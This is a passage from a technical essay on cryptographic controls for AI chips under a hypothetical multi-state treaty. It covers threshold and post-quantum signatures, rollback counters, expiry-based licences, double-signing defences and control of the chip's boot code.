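Some signature schemes let the parties do the weighted sum on pieces of the signature instead of pieces of the key. Schnorr signatures are the standard example. They use a fixed point *B* on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but infeasible, on today's computers, to work backwards to the number. The private key is a number *s* and the public key is *s*·*B*. To sign, the key holder does the following:

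1. Pick a random one-time number *r*, called a nonce, and compute *R* = *r*·*B*.
2. Compute a challenge *c* by hashing *R*, the public key and the message.
3. Compute *z* = *r* + *c*·*s*. The signature is the pair (*R*, *z*).

The verifier checks that *z*·*B* equals *R* + *c*·(*s*·*B*), which it can do without knowing *r* or *s*.

Since *s* is a weighted sum of shares, each party can compute its own part of *z*. Suppose the first and third parties choose the nonces 4 and 9, and the challenge is 4. The first party computes 4 + 4 × 7 × 10 = 284, which reduces to 9 modulo 11. The third computes 9 + 4 × 5 × 5 = 109, which reduces to 10. Their sum is 19, which reduces to 8. A single signer with the whole key, 7, would combine the nonces into 4 + 9 = 13, which reduces to 2, and compute 2 + 4 × 7 = 30, which also reduces to 8. The two parties have produced the same signature without either learning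 the other's share.

FROST turns this idea into a protocol that resists cheating. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify it in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, an "informational" document from the Internet Research Task Force, which is not a standard. A device that can check Ed25519, a common Schnorr-type signature, can check a FROST signature without any changes.

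The specification leaves the method of key generation open. A trusted dealer can make the key and hand out the shares, but would then know the key. Rival states would have to generate it together, which they can do by adding lines. Each party picks a random line and privately sends each other party one point on it. Each party then adds up the numbers it holds to get its share. The table shows how three parties could arrive at the shares used above.

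| Party | Private line | Value for A (*x* = 1) | Value for B (*x* = 2) | Value for C (*x* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + *x* | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1 + 5*x* | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 4 + 8*x* | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Sum | 7 + 3*x* | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Nobody ever computes the 7. Each party publishes its own constant multiplied by *B*, and the sum of these points is the joint public key.

Contributors can cheat here too. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) lists conditions for a joint sharing of this type, including at least one honest contributor. Everyone must also commit to their random numbers before anyone reveals anything, or the last to move could choose a number that steers the total. The parties must check that the values each contributor sends out lie on a single curve. If B sent C a wrong value, any quorum that included C would later produce invalid signatures,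 and C might be blamed.

Signing takes two rounds. A coordinator, which holds no key share, picks the signers and passes messages between them.

In round one, each signer *i* generates two secret nonces, *dᵢ* and *eᵢ*, and sends the coordinator the points *dᵢ*·*B* and *eᵢ*·*B* as commitments.

In round two, the coordinator sends every signer the policy and the full list of commitments. Each signer checks that its own commitments are on the list, then hashes the public key, the policy, the list and its own identifier to get a number *ρᵢ*, called the binding factor. It adds up everyone's commitments, with the second of each pair multiplied by that signer's binding factor, to get *R*. From *R* it computes the challenge *c*, and it returns the partial signature

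*zᵢ* = *dᵢ* + *ρᵢ*·*eᵢ* + *c*·*λᵢ*·*sᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is its key share and *λᵢ* its weight. It then deletes the nonces. If it used the same nonces for several signatures, the others would soon have enough equations to solve for its share.

The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get *z* and checks the result against the joint public key before publishing it. The binding factor, which distinguishes FROST from earlier schemes, ties each partial signature to one policy and one list of commitments, so an attacker who opens many sessions at once can't combine pieces from different sessions into a forgery.

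### When a signer drops out

FROST produces a signature only if every signer chosen for the session finishes it. Suppose A, B, C and D start a session under a 4-of-5 rule and D stops responding after the first round. The other three can't complete the signature, even if E is willing to replace D, because the weights and binding factors are calculated for a group that includes D. The coordinator has to start again with E and fresh nonces.

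A malformed partial signature also ruins the session, but the coordinator can identify the sender by checking each partial signature against a public key for that party's share. A party that sends nothing leaves no comparable evidence. Connolly and colleagues expect the application to detect this, and suggest excluding the offender from later runs.

A state could take advantage of this by agreeing to every session, stalling each one and blaming the network. A coordinator can limit the delay by overlapping sessions, starting a new one whenever *m* signers are free. A signer becomes free again only after giving a valid answer, so a party that stalls can hold up only one session. If at most *n* − *m* parties stall, they can block at most *n* − *m* sessions, so one of the first *n* − *m* + 1 will finish. For a 4-of-5 rule, two sessions are enough.

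Separate signatures avoid the problem, because nobody's signature depends on who else signs. Neither method helps if so many parties refuse to sign that no quorum remains.

### What the choice means for rival states

The main advantage of separate signatures is that they show who signed. If two conflicting policies appear under a 4-of-5 rule, at least three parties must have signed both, and anyone with the two files can name them. Two threshold signatures would only show that the joint key was used twice. The coordinators would know who took part, but everyone else would have to trust their records. A threshold signature also looks the same whether it comes from a genuine quorum or from a thief with *m* shares.

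It is harder to prove that a party did *not* sign something. Petrie and Aarne think this would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the party's private key, whichever method the treaty uses.

Some governments may prefer anonymity, for example to approve a cap that an ally opposes. But double signing is one of the main ways to cheat under this kind of treaty, and it is much easier to deter if the culprits can be identified. A compromise may eventually be possible. *Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) announced an extension that attaches the signers' identities to a joint signature without changing its format, though the announcement comes from the company selling the product.

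Joint signing also requires rivals' machines to exchange messages. With separate signatures, each state can sign in its own vault on its own schedule, and a courier can carry the result out. FROST needs two rounds of messages, although the signers can prepare the first before there is a policy to sign. The delay matters little for a policy that changes every few months. The greater concern is that the device holding a state's key share must process messages from rivals while the share is in use.

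A joint session is safer in one respect, because a separate signature remains valid after the party that made it changes its mind. If A and B sign a proposal in January and nobody else does, C and D could add their signatures in June, even if A and B no longer want it. A failed FROST session leaves nothing that anyone can complete later without the original signers. Parties that sign separately would therefore want each proposal to state a date after which chips will no longer install it.

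A single signature saves space, which is the usual argument for it, but the saving hardly matters to a guarantee processor that loads whole firmware images. An Ed25519 public key takes 32 bytes and a signature 64, so a 4-of-5 rule needs 416 bytes for five keys and four signatures, against 96 for one of each. That difference could matter on a blockchain, where users pay for every byte. If permanent storage is scarce, the chip can keep a 32-byte hash of the table of keys and read the table itself from the update.

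When the membership changes, a chip that counts separate signatures needs a new table of keys. With a threshold key, the parties can issue new shares of the same key without updating the chips, but if enough old shares have been kept, they can still be combined to produce a valid signature.

Generating a joint key requires far more mutual trust than generating separate ones. With separate keys, each state uses its own random numbers and equipment, so a mistake compromises only that state's vote. A flaw in a joint procedure could expose the whole key, and the states might not find out until someone used it.

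The same goes for auditing software. A counting chip needs an ordinary signature check and a short loop around it, and each state can sign with any correct implementation, including a secret one. Joint signing makes the chip's task slightly simpler, but every party then has to run compatible protocol software that handles both its own secret and its rivals' messages. Tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules (HSMs) normally store signing keys, but Porechna points out in the July paper that ordinary HSM firmware doesn't implement partial signatures. States would need custom firmware or would have to keep their shares somewhere else.

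Separate signatures therefore look like the better choice for about five rival blocs commissioning chips designed for the treaty. A threshold signature makes more sense if the verifier can accept only one key and nobody can change it, as may be the case for chips already in use. Even then, a manufacturer that once held the whole key could split it among the parties but could hardly prove it had kept no copy.

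Joint signing is also useful within a party. The group of nine small states described earlier could hold one threshold key, so that the chip checks a single signature from the group and the group can change its membership without involving anyone else. Fireblocks and BitGo, which provide infrastructure for holding digital assets, already use threshold signatures at this scale to produce ordinary blockchain signatures.

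### Signatures that survive quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key behind an elliptic-curve public key. Every chip under the treaty would contain such public keys, so an attacker could wait for such a computer and then use it to sign any policy for chips that still trusted those keys.

Chips last long enough for the quantum threat to matter. By the earlier estimates, treaty chips would become widespread between 2032 and 2034. A US executive order of June 2026, cited in Porechna's July paper, requires federal high-value and high-impact systems to move to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. Treaty chips that relied on elliptic curves would therefore become widespread after the US deadline for replacing such signatures in its own most important systems. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures from the start, partly because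 AI may speed up progress in quantum computing.

In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published standards for two such schemes. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions.

A treaty based on counting separate signatures can adopt either ML-DSA or SLH-DSA by changing the signature check and the keys. This adds some data, but a negligible amount for an AI chip. With the smallest version of ML-DSA, public keys are 1,312 bytes and signatures are 2,420 bytes, so five keys and four signatures take about 16 kilobytes. With the most compact version of SLH-DSA, they take about 32 kilobytes.

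Joint signing is much harder, even though ML-DSA resembles a Schnorr signature. The private key *s* is a list of small numbers. The signer picks a random list *y*, also of fairly small numbers, derives a challenge *c* from *y* and the message, and computes *z* = *y* + *c*·*s*. If any entry of *z* is too large, *z* could leak information about the key, so the signer discards it and tries again.

Both features make it difficult to share the key. In Schnorr's scheme, weights like 7 and 5 do no harm because a partial signature can be any number. In ML-DSA, large weights turn small shares into large ones, and the result then fails the size check. The parties must also find out together whether an attempt has failed, without revealing the failed answer to each other.

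*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues) deals with this by giving the parties shares that stay small. Each party tests its partial signature before revealing it, and the group runs several attempts in parallel so that one is likely to succeed. The output is a standard ML-DSA signature, and the parties can generate the key without a dealer. The scheme supports up to six parties, each of which sends between 21 kilobytes and about 1 megabyte per signature on average. In tests, a signing attempt between continents took less than a second. The scheme stays secure even if most of the parties are dishonest, provided fewer than *m* of them collude.

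That would be enough for the five-party treaty, but not for a group of nine states that wanted a joint key. *Quorus*, by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, supports any number of parties by having them jointly compute the steps that need secrecy. The scheme assumes an honest majority, which is a serious limitation for rivals. Under a 4-of-5 rule, three colluding parties should not be able to sign anything, but a scheme that needs three honest parties out of five can't guarantee that. According to Celi and colleagues, *Quorus* also takes 23 or 79 online rounds, depending on the settings, compared with an average of four for their own scheme. The extra rounds would slow signing for states that kept their key shares offline and carried each message by hand.

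Kao and Chang (2026), in *TALUS*, reduce this to two online rounds for any number of parties, again with an honest majority, or to one round if the parties trust secure hardware. They also prove that in a class of threshold schemes where the parties reveal the sum of their random lists, an attacker can efficiently recover the key after it has been used for about a billion (2³⁰) signatures. States that sign a few policies a year would never get near this number. But if they also used the joint key to sign a separate licence every three months for each of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, they would reach it in a little over 13 years. Signing one licence that covers every chip avoids the problem.

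Hash-based schemes are less suited to threshold signing. SLH-DSA derives its secret values by hashing a secret seed, and hashing does not preserve the arithmetic that secret sharing relies on, so the parties cannot simply hash their shares of the seed to get shares of those values. Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas showed that, if the parties treat the hash function as a black box, any protocol for jointly producing these signatures must compute the hash function jointly, which takes a great deal of computation. They regard this as a strong argument against adopting SLH-DSA wherever someone may later want threshold signing.

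There is a way around this for older hash-based schemes, in which the signer must track which one-time keys it has used. *Haystack* (Kelsey, Lucks and Lang, 2026) describes a very efficient method that supports up to about a hundred groups of signers, which is enough for a 4-of-5 rule, with its five minimal groups. But the method needs several gigabytes of reference data and a trusted dealer, and rival states are likely to have trouble finding a dealer they all trust.

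Porechna mentions another hash-based proposal, PRAWNS, in the September paper. It is only a research preview so far, and it needs a dealer to generate the key. PRAWNS requires *m* > (*n* + *f*)/2, where *f* is the number of corrupt parties. This is equivalent to the earlier condition for preventing double signing, 2*m* − *n* > *f*.

In January 2026, NIST issued a call for threshold schemes, which asks teams to present a preview before they submit a full package with a specification, open-source code and test results. By November, NIST (2026) had listed 60 previews from three rounds, the last of which ended in October, but had not yet set deadlines for the full packages. The previews include FROST, Haystack and three schemes for threshold ML-DSA: Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. The Mithril and TALUS teams report that patents or pending patents may apply.

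The process is also not designed to produce a standard. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandao and Peralta, 2026) says that public analysis of the submissions will inform a report that describes the schemes and may recommend further steps. States that wanted to start making chips in 2027 could use standardized ML-DSA for separate signatures, but for a joint signature they would have to choose a recent research protocol themselves.

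### Separating approval from the signature

Porechna's two papers argue that this difficulty is largely avoidable. A threshold signature both authenticates the signers and proves that enough of them signed. Only the second function needs a threshold, so a system can authenticate signers with ordinary signatures and handle the threshold separately.

The July paper proposes a "dual gate", intended for companies that hold digital assets. Each party signs its approval with an ordinary key. The parties also hold shares of two secret numbers, *k*₁ and *k*₂, which they generated jointly. To approve an operation, a party releases its share of *k*₁·*x* + *k*₂, where *x* is a hash derived from the operation. The verifier accepts only if it receives enough valid signatures and enough correct shares, which it checks against commitments made during setup. A thief who steals *m* signing keys therefore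 still fails without the shares, which the parties can store separately. Algorithm 1 has no such second check.

The protection doesn't carry over well to chips that work offline. Each pair of secret numbers can be used for only one approval, because approving reveals the shares. The paper therefore relies on a verifier that accepts each pair once, in an order that every system can see. Millions of disconnected chips have no such common record. Publishing a genuine policy makes the shares for that round public. A thief with the signing keys of the parties that approved it could then reuse those shares to approve a different policy, and any chip that had not yet installed the genuine one would accept the fake.

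The September paper compares six ways of distributing signing authority, using three properties: an unmodified verifier accepts the result as an ordinary signature, no single participant or device can authorize alone, and the parties can change the signature scheme without rebuilding the threshold system. None of the six has all three, although the paper doesn't claim that no design could. Threshold signatures lack the last property. An HSM that holds the complete key and signs after checking *m* approvals doesn't stop a single device from authorizing alone, and rival states would also have to agree on whose territory to keep it in.

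Counting separate signatures loses only compatibility with an unmodified verifier, which matters little when the parties are commissioning a new guarantee processor anyway. Porechna works for EternaX Labs, which publishes a reference implementation of the dual gate and so has an interest in alternatives to threshold signatures. But simple counting, which is nobody's proprietary product, does just as well in the comparison.

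Counting separate signatures also lets the parties change algorithms one at a time, as long as the chip can check both the old and the new signatures. They could also use different algorithms permanently, which may appeal to a state that distrusts American standards, but everyone would have more code to audit. Suppose that under a 4-of-5 rule two parties still use elliptic-curve keys when an attacker gets a quantum computer that can break them. The attacker can forge two signatures and needs two more. If all five parties held shares of one elliptic-curve key, the attacker could sign alone.

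## How a chip checks an update and refuses old ones

A chip that only counts signatures can be returned to an old policy. Suppose the parties agree on a generous training cap in 2032 and tighten it in 2033. The signatures on the 2032 file are still valid, so Algorithm 1, the counting procedure in the FlexHEG design, would still accept that file in 2034. An operator who dislikes the tighter cap could restore the old one with a saved copy of the file, without stealing any keys. Engineers call it *rollback* when someone returns a device to an older version that its signers once approved.

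Petrie and Aarne list rollback protection separately, among the hardware features that a guarantee processor should have, and don't explain how it would work with the signature count. Ordinary devices have the same problem, and most parts of a solution already exist.

### The full acceptance check

Firmware updates often travel with a manifest, a signed cover sheet that describes the update. IETF's *RFC 9124*, in which the Internet Engineering Task Force sets out what a manifest for small connected devices should contain, includes a sequence number that only ever increases, so that nobody can revert an update. The IETF list also has entries for the device's vendor and class and for an expiration time. Adding these to the signature count gives the following check:

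```
accept(policy, signatures):
    if not quorum(hash(policy), signatures):       reject
    if policy.device_class != chip.device_class:   reject
    if policy.version <= chip.counter:             reject
    if policy.expiry <= chip.clock:                reject
    install(policy)
    advance chip.counter to policy.version
```

Here `policy` means the whole file, including its class, version number and expiry date, so the signatures cover all of them. If the signatures covered only the rules, an operator could relabel policy 11 as policy 13.

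The class check matters when different chips have different rules. *ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) points out that a manufacturer may use one key to sign updates for several variants of a device, and each device must install only the right one. Without this check, an operator under a treaty might load a lenient policy, written for chips that only run finished models, onto chips built for training. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the documentation for an open-source security chip, describes a finer check that lets a signer restrict a signature to particular device IDs. Rival states may not want this option, because a quorum could use it to write a policy for one country's chips alone.

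Suppose a training chip with a 4-of-5 rule holds policy 11, which expires on 31 March 2034. On 10 March its operator installs policy 12, which has a lower cap and expires on 30 June. The next day the operator regrets this and loads policy 11 again.

| Check | Policy 12, on 10 March | Policy 11, on 11 March |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum | A, B, D and E signed: pass | All five signed: pass |
| Device class | Training: pass | Training: pass |
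| Version above counter | 12 is above 11: pass | 11 is not above 12: **reject** |
| Expiry date | 30 June: pass | 31 March: would pass |
| Counter afterwards | 12 | 12 |

Policy 11 has more signatures than policy 12 and has not expired, so only the counter stops the chip from accepting it. A policy from 2032 would also fail the expiry check. The two checks partly back each other up, since the counter still works if someone sets the clock back.

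The chip should install the new policy before it advances the counter, in case the power fails between the two steps. If it advanced the counter first, it could restart with only the old policy, which it must reject. If it installs first, it could restart with policy 12 but a counter that still reads 11, and the operator could try to put policy 11 back. The guarantee processor must therefore finish advancing the counter before it lets the AI chip run the operator's computations. Before advancing the counter, it could run a quick self-test of the new policy and return to the old one if the test fails.

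### A counter that only goes up

The counter is useful only if the chip's owner, who physically possesses the chip, can't turn it back. The usual solution is fuses. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*, the manual page for its Jetson line of small computers, describes a method called ratcheting, in which software can burn a fuse bit from 0 to 1 but can't change it back. NVIDIA's H100 also has rollback protection, according to a product brief quoted in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024).

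A fuse counter records its value as the number of burned bits, and each increase burns one more. It can't use ordinary binary because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean resetting two burned bits.

Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips, works this way. Aarne and Petrie name it and OpenTitan as promising examples of open-source security design for an international project. The *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group behind Caliptra, allows only the chip's read-only startup code to burn the fuses. That code burns them before any replaceable firmware runs, and only when an authenticated file calls for it, so an attacker who takes over the running firmware can't raise the counter. The recommended layout uses three fuses for each bit and counts the bit as burned if any of the three is, because a fuse is far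 more likely to fail to burn than to burn by itself. An interrupted burn can't lower the value, and the chip completes it at the next start.

The drawback is that fuses run out. A field of 32 fuses, with three for each bit, can count only to ten. If the parties issued a policy every three months, they would fill it in two and a half years. Caliptra's counter for its own firmware has 128 bits, according to CHIPS Alliance. A counter that size would last 32 years at the same rate, but less than 11 if policies changed monthly. Aarne and Petrie suggest one-month lifetimes for the earliest firmware so that the parties can fix bugs quickly. A chip with a full counter still enforces the highest minimum it reached, but it can't tell later policies apart by age, so an operator could switch among any that had not expired.

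The parties can save fuses by giving each policy both a version number and a minimum version that the chip will accept from then on. Caliptra does this for some components, so version 10 can leave the minimum at 7. A company's customers can then go back to version 8 if version 10 causes problems. Under a treaty, the same arrangement would let an operator pick the loosest policy from versions 7 to 10. The minimum should therefore rise with every update that tightens a rule or fixes a security flaw. It need not rise when an update only loosens the rules, because an operator who returns to a stricter policy harms nobody else.

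OpenTitan avoids the capacity problem by keeping its minimum version numbers in protected flash memory. According to OpenTitan's *Software APIs*, each is 32 bits long, enough to count quarterly policies for a billion years. Flash can be rewritten, however, so this relies on access controls rather than an irreversible physical change. Petrie warns that signing the stored record would stop simple edits but not replay, where an attacker saves the memory's entire contents and restores them later. A treaty chip could keep the policy counter in fuses and less important records in flash.

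A large range also makes a "fast-forward" attack possible. The Update Framework, a system for securing software updates, describes this as raising a version number so far that the device treats every later update as a rollback. If a chip accepted a policy with the highest possible 32-bit number, it could never accept another. Under a signing rule, this would take *m* stolen keys or a bad mistake by the parties, but they could not repair the damage by signing something else. As a simple safeguard, the chip could reject any policy whose number is more than, say, 20 above its counter.

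The parties will also make ordinary mistakes. If policy 12 has a bug that blocks legitimate work, chips that have installed it can't go back to policy 11, so the parties have to relabel the rules from policy 11 as policy 13 and sign them again. CHIPS Alliance prescribes much the same remedy when a Caliptra release raises the minimum by mistake. This remedy needs a new quorum, and a party whose rivals suffer more from the bug may be slow to sign. The update function must also still work despite the bug, which is a good reason to keep the acceptance check in code that an ordinary policy can't replace.

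### Updates that never arrive

An operator who dislikes policy 12 can refuse to install it, which is easier than rolling back to an older policy. The counter doesn't prevent this, because the chip has no way to detect that policy 12 exists. The Update Framework calls the similar attack on ordinary software an "indefinite freeze". The victim there is usually a user who wants the update, whereas here the device's owner is the one withholding it.

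An operator can also withhold only some updates. In an early draft of the IETF document, Moran describes a device that has been offline for a long time. An attacker gives it an update that is newer than the one it has but older than the latest, and the device accepts it because its number is higher. Suppose a chip holds policy 5 and the current policy is 12. If policy 8 had a security flaw, an operator could move the chip to policy 8 and stop there.

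Expiry dates deal with both cases. Aarne and Petrie would give each update a lifetime, for example three months, after which the chip locks down or falls back on a restrictive baseline policy. In the example above, the chip would reject policy 8 because it had expired, and policy 5 would have stopped working long before.

A second method is FlexHEG's periodic licence, which specifies the lowest version still allowed. Asokan and colleagues describe a similar feature in The Update Framework, where one key is regularly used to sign a statement of the latest version, even when nothing has changed. Because the licence is separate from the policy, the parties can retire a policy early. If they find a flaw in policy 12 in April, they can sign policy 13 and name it as the minimum in the next licence, without waiting for policy 12 to expire in June.

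The licence needs its own date or serial number, or the operator could replay an old one. It also needs a signing rule at least as strict as the one for policies. If two out of five parties could sign a licence, they could set the minimum to policy 50 when no such policy exists, and every chip that received only that licence would stop.

Both methods require the chip to track how much time has passed. A real-time clock needs a battery to keep running while the chip is unplugged, and the chip must treat its policy as expired if the battery dies. The chip can't rely on the data centre's network for the time, because the operator controls the network. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) notes that an attacker who impersonates a time service could trick a computer into accepting expired credentials. One partial safeguard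 is to put a signing date in every policy and never let the clock show a time earlier than the latest signing date the chip has seen. This limits how far back anyone can set the clock, but it doesn't show how long ago the last policy arrived.

A chip can instead count its own clock cycles, which needs no battery, as in Petrie's 2024 design. Each licence names one chip, carries an ID that must be higher than any the chip has used before, and allows a fixed number of cycles. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles per second.

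However, a cycle counter measures use instead of time. An operator could load 10,000 chips with a three-month allowance, store them for two years, and then run them for three months under a policy everyone else had long since replaced. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports to reduce this risk. Operators could also save up unused licences, so Petrie proposes that regulators demand signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more. Both remedies bring back some of the monitoring that an automatic check should make unnecessary. A real-time clock looks like the better choice for a treaty if engineers can protect it as well as they protect the keys.

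### Licences that answer a random challenge

Petrie's off-switches avoid stored records altogether. As Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each of the thousands of circuits, called security blocks, controls a piece of logic that the chip can't do without. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number, the challenge.
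2. The chip's owner sends the challenge to whoever authorises use of the chip.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that challenge and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its allowance. Each operation then uses up one unit, and the block halts its piece of logic when the allowance reaches zero.

An old licence is useless because the challenge it answers will almost certainly never recur. Petrie estimates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new challenge matching any earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵. The block doesn't need to keep any data while the power is off, so an attacker has no stored state to roll back. An operator can't save a chip's allowance by switching the chip off, because that erases the allowance. The operator could still keep the chip powered on but idle, since the allowance falls only with use.

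Petrie describes a variant for designers who don't trust random number generators. It builds each challenge from a block's ID and a fuse counter, and daily licences for five years would use up about 2,000 fuse bits per block.

Challenges have to leave the data centre, which is a drawback for secretive operators. Petrie estimates that a set of challenges takes about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, and acknowledges that this may raise fears of leaks at sites with no network connection. An ordinary licence only has to enter the data centre. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in one direction only, but challenges couldn't leave through the same link.

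The number of signatures is a bigger problem for a multi-party rule. Petrie recommends that several independent parties should have to cooperate to use the keys. Petrie's estimate assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day, so the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would need about 40 billion licences a day, or 470,000 a second. One signature could cover a long list of challenges, but each block would then need extra circuitry to check that its own challenge was on the list. Either way, the parties would have to keep these keys in automated systems that are always online.

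That is a poor way to handle the keys that authorise policies, which the parties might use four times a year. They could keep two sets, with policy keys offline and licence keys online. A thief who stole enough licence keys could keep chips running but could not give them a looser policy. The separation is less useful if the licences also force chips to update, because the thief could then keep chips on an old policy indefinitely. Expiry dates in the policies themselves would prevent this.

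### The advantage of installing last

Suppose a new policy cuts the training cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Bloc A installs it on the first day, while bloc B waits three months, until the old policy is about to expire. B breaks no rule that its chips enforce. With 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, B could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those 90 days, three times the new cap. A can't do the same because its chips' counters have already advanced.

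Aarne and Petrie raise this problem for agreements where owners merely report which version they run. Under such an agreement, the delay could last for as long as an owner misreports its version. They point out that allowing rollback is no better, since a state could report installing the new policy and then secretly return to the old one. Expiry limits the advantage of delaying to one lifetime, but each bloc still has a reason to update last, and if both wait, every restriction takes effect as late as possible.

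A start date would remove most of the incentive to delay. The parties could sign policy 12 in January and have it take effect at midnight on 31 March, the moment policy 11 expires. A chip that received it early would store it and keep applying policy 11 until then. An operator who delayed would gain nothing, because policy 11 would end at the same moment everywhere. This needs real-time clocks and fixed calendar dates. If a policy lasted for three months from the day of installation, an operator could push back its end date by installing it late.

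The drawback is a slower response to danger. If the parties learned in January that training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP were unsafe, their chips would keep allowing them until the end of March. Monthly lifetimes would shorten the wait, but the parties would have to gather a quorum every month. In emergencies, they might let an update take effect immediately and accept the resulting unfairness.

### Two policies with the same number

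The counter compares only version numbers. If enough parties sign two different policies with the same number, both are valid. Under a 4-of-5 rule, for example, A, B and C could sign a strict policy 12 with D and a loose policy 12 with E. Each chip accepts whichever one it receives first and then rejects the other. A, B and C could install the strict policy in the data centres that D can inspect, and the loose one in a data centre that D doesn't know about.

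Policy 13 would put all the chips back on the same policy if every operator installed it. The conspirators could avoid this by also signing two versions of policy 13. The parties could make it harder for a chip to rejoin the others unnoticed by having each policy include the hash of the one before it. A chip on the loose policy 12 would then reject the genuine policy 13, and could install no further updates unless the double signers kept supplying them. The IETF list includes a similar condition, which specifies what must already be installed. The disadvantage is that a chip that missed an update would have to install every missing policy in order.

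Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each party's private key inside a guarantee processor, which would prevent double signing. The processor would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed, keep a record, and refuse to sign a second policy 12. The serial numbers could also expose secret signatures. If A's published approvals carried the numbers 41, 42 and 44, the other parties could demand to see number 43. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The most obvious difficulty is that the record gives no protection if the party has another copy of its key, either outside the processor or in a backup processor with a separate record.

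Chips can also report a hash of the policy they run, since the version number alone can't distinguish the two files, which are both numbered 12. Asokan and colleagues built an update system in which a device proves to a local controller that it has installed the right firmware, but they assumed that nobody would attack the device physically, which isn't a safe assumption for treaty chips. Reports also don't cover chips that never send them. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit while running them in a secret data centre.

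A public log of every signed policy would let the other states spot a conflict, but only if the conspirators published both files. The chip must therefore require proof of publication. Syta and colleagues propose providing it through witness cosigning, in which a device accepts a statement only if a group of independent witnesses has also signed it. The witnesses can check, for example, that only one file exists for each version number, and they can publish what they sign. They needn't judge whether the statement is right. The device can check their signatures offline.

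For a chip treaty, the witnesses could be smaller states, universities and companies from several blocs. Suppose there are 100 witnesses and a chip requires signatures from 67. For both versions of policy 12 to pass, at least 34 witnesses would have to sign both, in addition to the three double-signing parties. If even one of the 67 witnesses who signed the loose version were honest and published it, D would find out. But 34 witnesses could also block any policy by refusing to sign, even one that all five parties wanted. The parties could lower the requirement to 51, so that blocking a policy would take 50 refusals, but two dishonest witnesses could then be enough to let conflicting versions pass.

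Syta and colleagues designed their protocol, CoSi, for much larger groups. In tests, over 8,000 witnesses cosigned a statement in about two seconds, and the combined signature was about as short as an individual one. But CoSi uses Schnorr signatures, which a quantum computer could break. A group of 100 doesn't need CoSi, because the witnesses can attach separate signatures, which Syta and colleagues consider practical for tens or perhaps a few hundred witnesses. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, 67 signatures take up about 160 kilobytes.

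Witness cosigning looks like the most useful of these remedies for rivals, because it doesn't require them to trust the double signers' equipment. It also needs no new hardware, only a second list of public keys in the guarantee processor.

### Who controls the code that does the checking

Whoever controls the chip's code controls all of these checks. In Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator's public key sits in the firmware, and the manufacturer's signature protects the firmware from changes. Petrie suggests that several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, should have to sign each licence. But whoever holds the manufacturer's key could sign new firmware that contains a different public key or skips the check. Petrie warns that a thief could steal that key, or an employee could introduce a back door. Even if a treaty put five states' keys on such a chip, the holder of the manufacturer's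 key could in practice still authorize updates alone.

An OpenTitan chip first runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. This code checks the signature on a second stage, which checks the next. The "Silicon Creator", the entity that set up the chip at the factory, signs the second stage and keeps its role for the life of the device. The chip's current owner signs the later stages. This arrangement suits a company that buys a security chip. Under a treaty, the parties would have to take over the creator's role, and the owner must not be able to replace any code that enforces the policy.

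The creator's keys are also hard to replace after a theft. OpenTitan can hold four keys of each of two types, and a factory can mark a stolen key as invalid on new chips. According to the documentation, this doesn't protect chips made before anyone knew of the theft.

Factories and repair shops need special access, which creates more ways to bypass these checks. OpenTitan accepts certain test keys when a chip is in its test or repair state, but not in normal operation. Caliptra has a fuse that switches off rollback protection. CHIPS Alliance intends it only for development and manufacturing, and tells manufacturers never to set it on a production device. If someone did, the chip would still count the parties' signatures correctly, but it would accept an old policy from 2032 if that policy hadn't expired.

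The policy signature is only meaningful if the same quorum also controls the guarantee processor's boot code, its debug access and every key that can replace its firmware. The parties could put the code that counts signatures in read-only memory, so that no key can change it. Any bug in that code would then be permanent, which is a reason to keep it very short. Any change to the software above it would need signatures from a quorum, including updates that the manufacturer considers routine.

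The manufacturer will want to keep signing the AI chip's own firmware. That is acceptable if the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, as in FlexHEG, because the check then doesn't rely on the AI chip's internal workings. If the guarantee logic instead ran as firmware on the AI chip, the quorum would also have to control the manufacturer's key for that chip.

Repairs would become more awkward, because a manufacturer would need approval from several governments to open up a faulty guarantee processor, possibly for a single broken part. It would probably be cheaper to make entering the test or repair state irreversible once a chip has left the factory. A chip that entered that state could never run a policy again, so some repairable chips would be scrapped.

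## How each state makes, guards and uses its key

A chip treats a valid signature as a party's consent, but the signature only shows that someone used the private key. The chip cannot check whether that person had the authority to sign and knew what the file contained, because that depends on arrangements inside each state. State B, for example, is one of five parties under a 4-of-5 rule and signs separately, with its own key, perhaps four times a year.

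### Making the key

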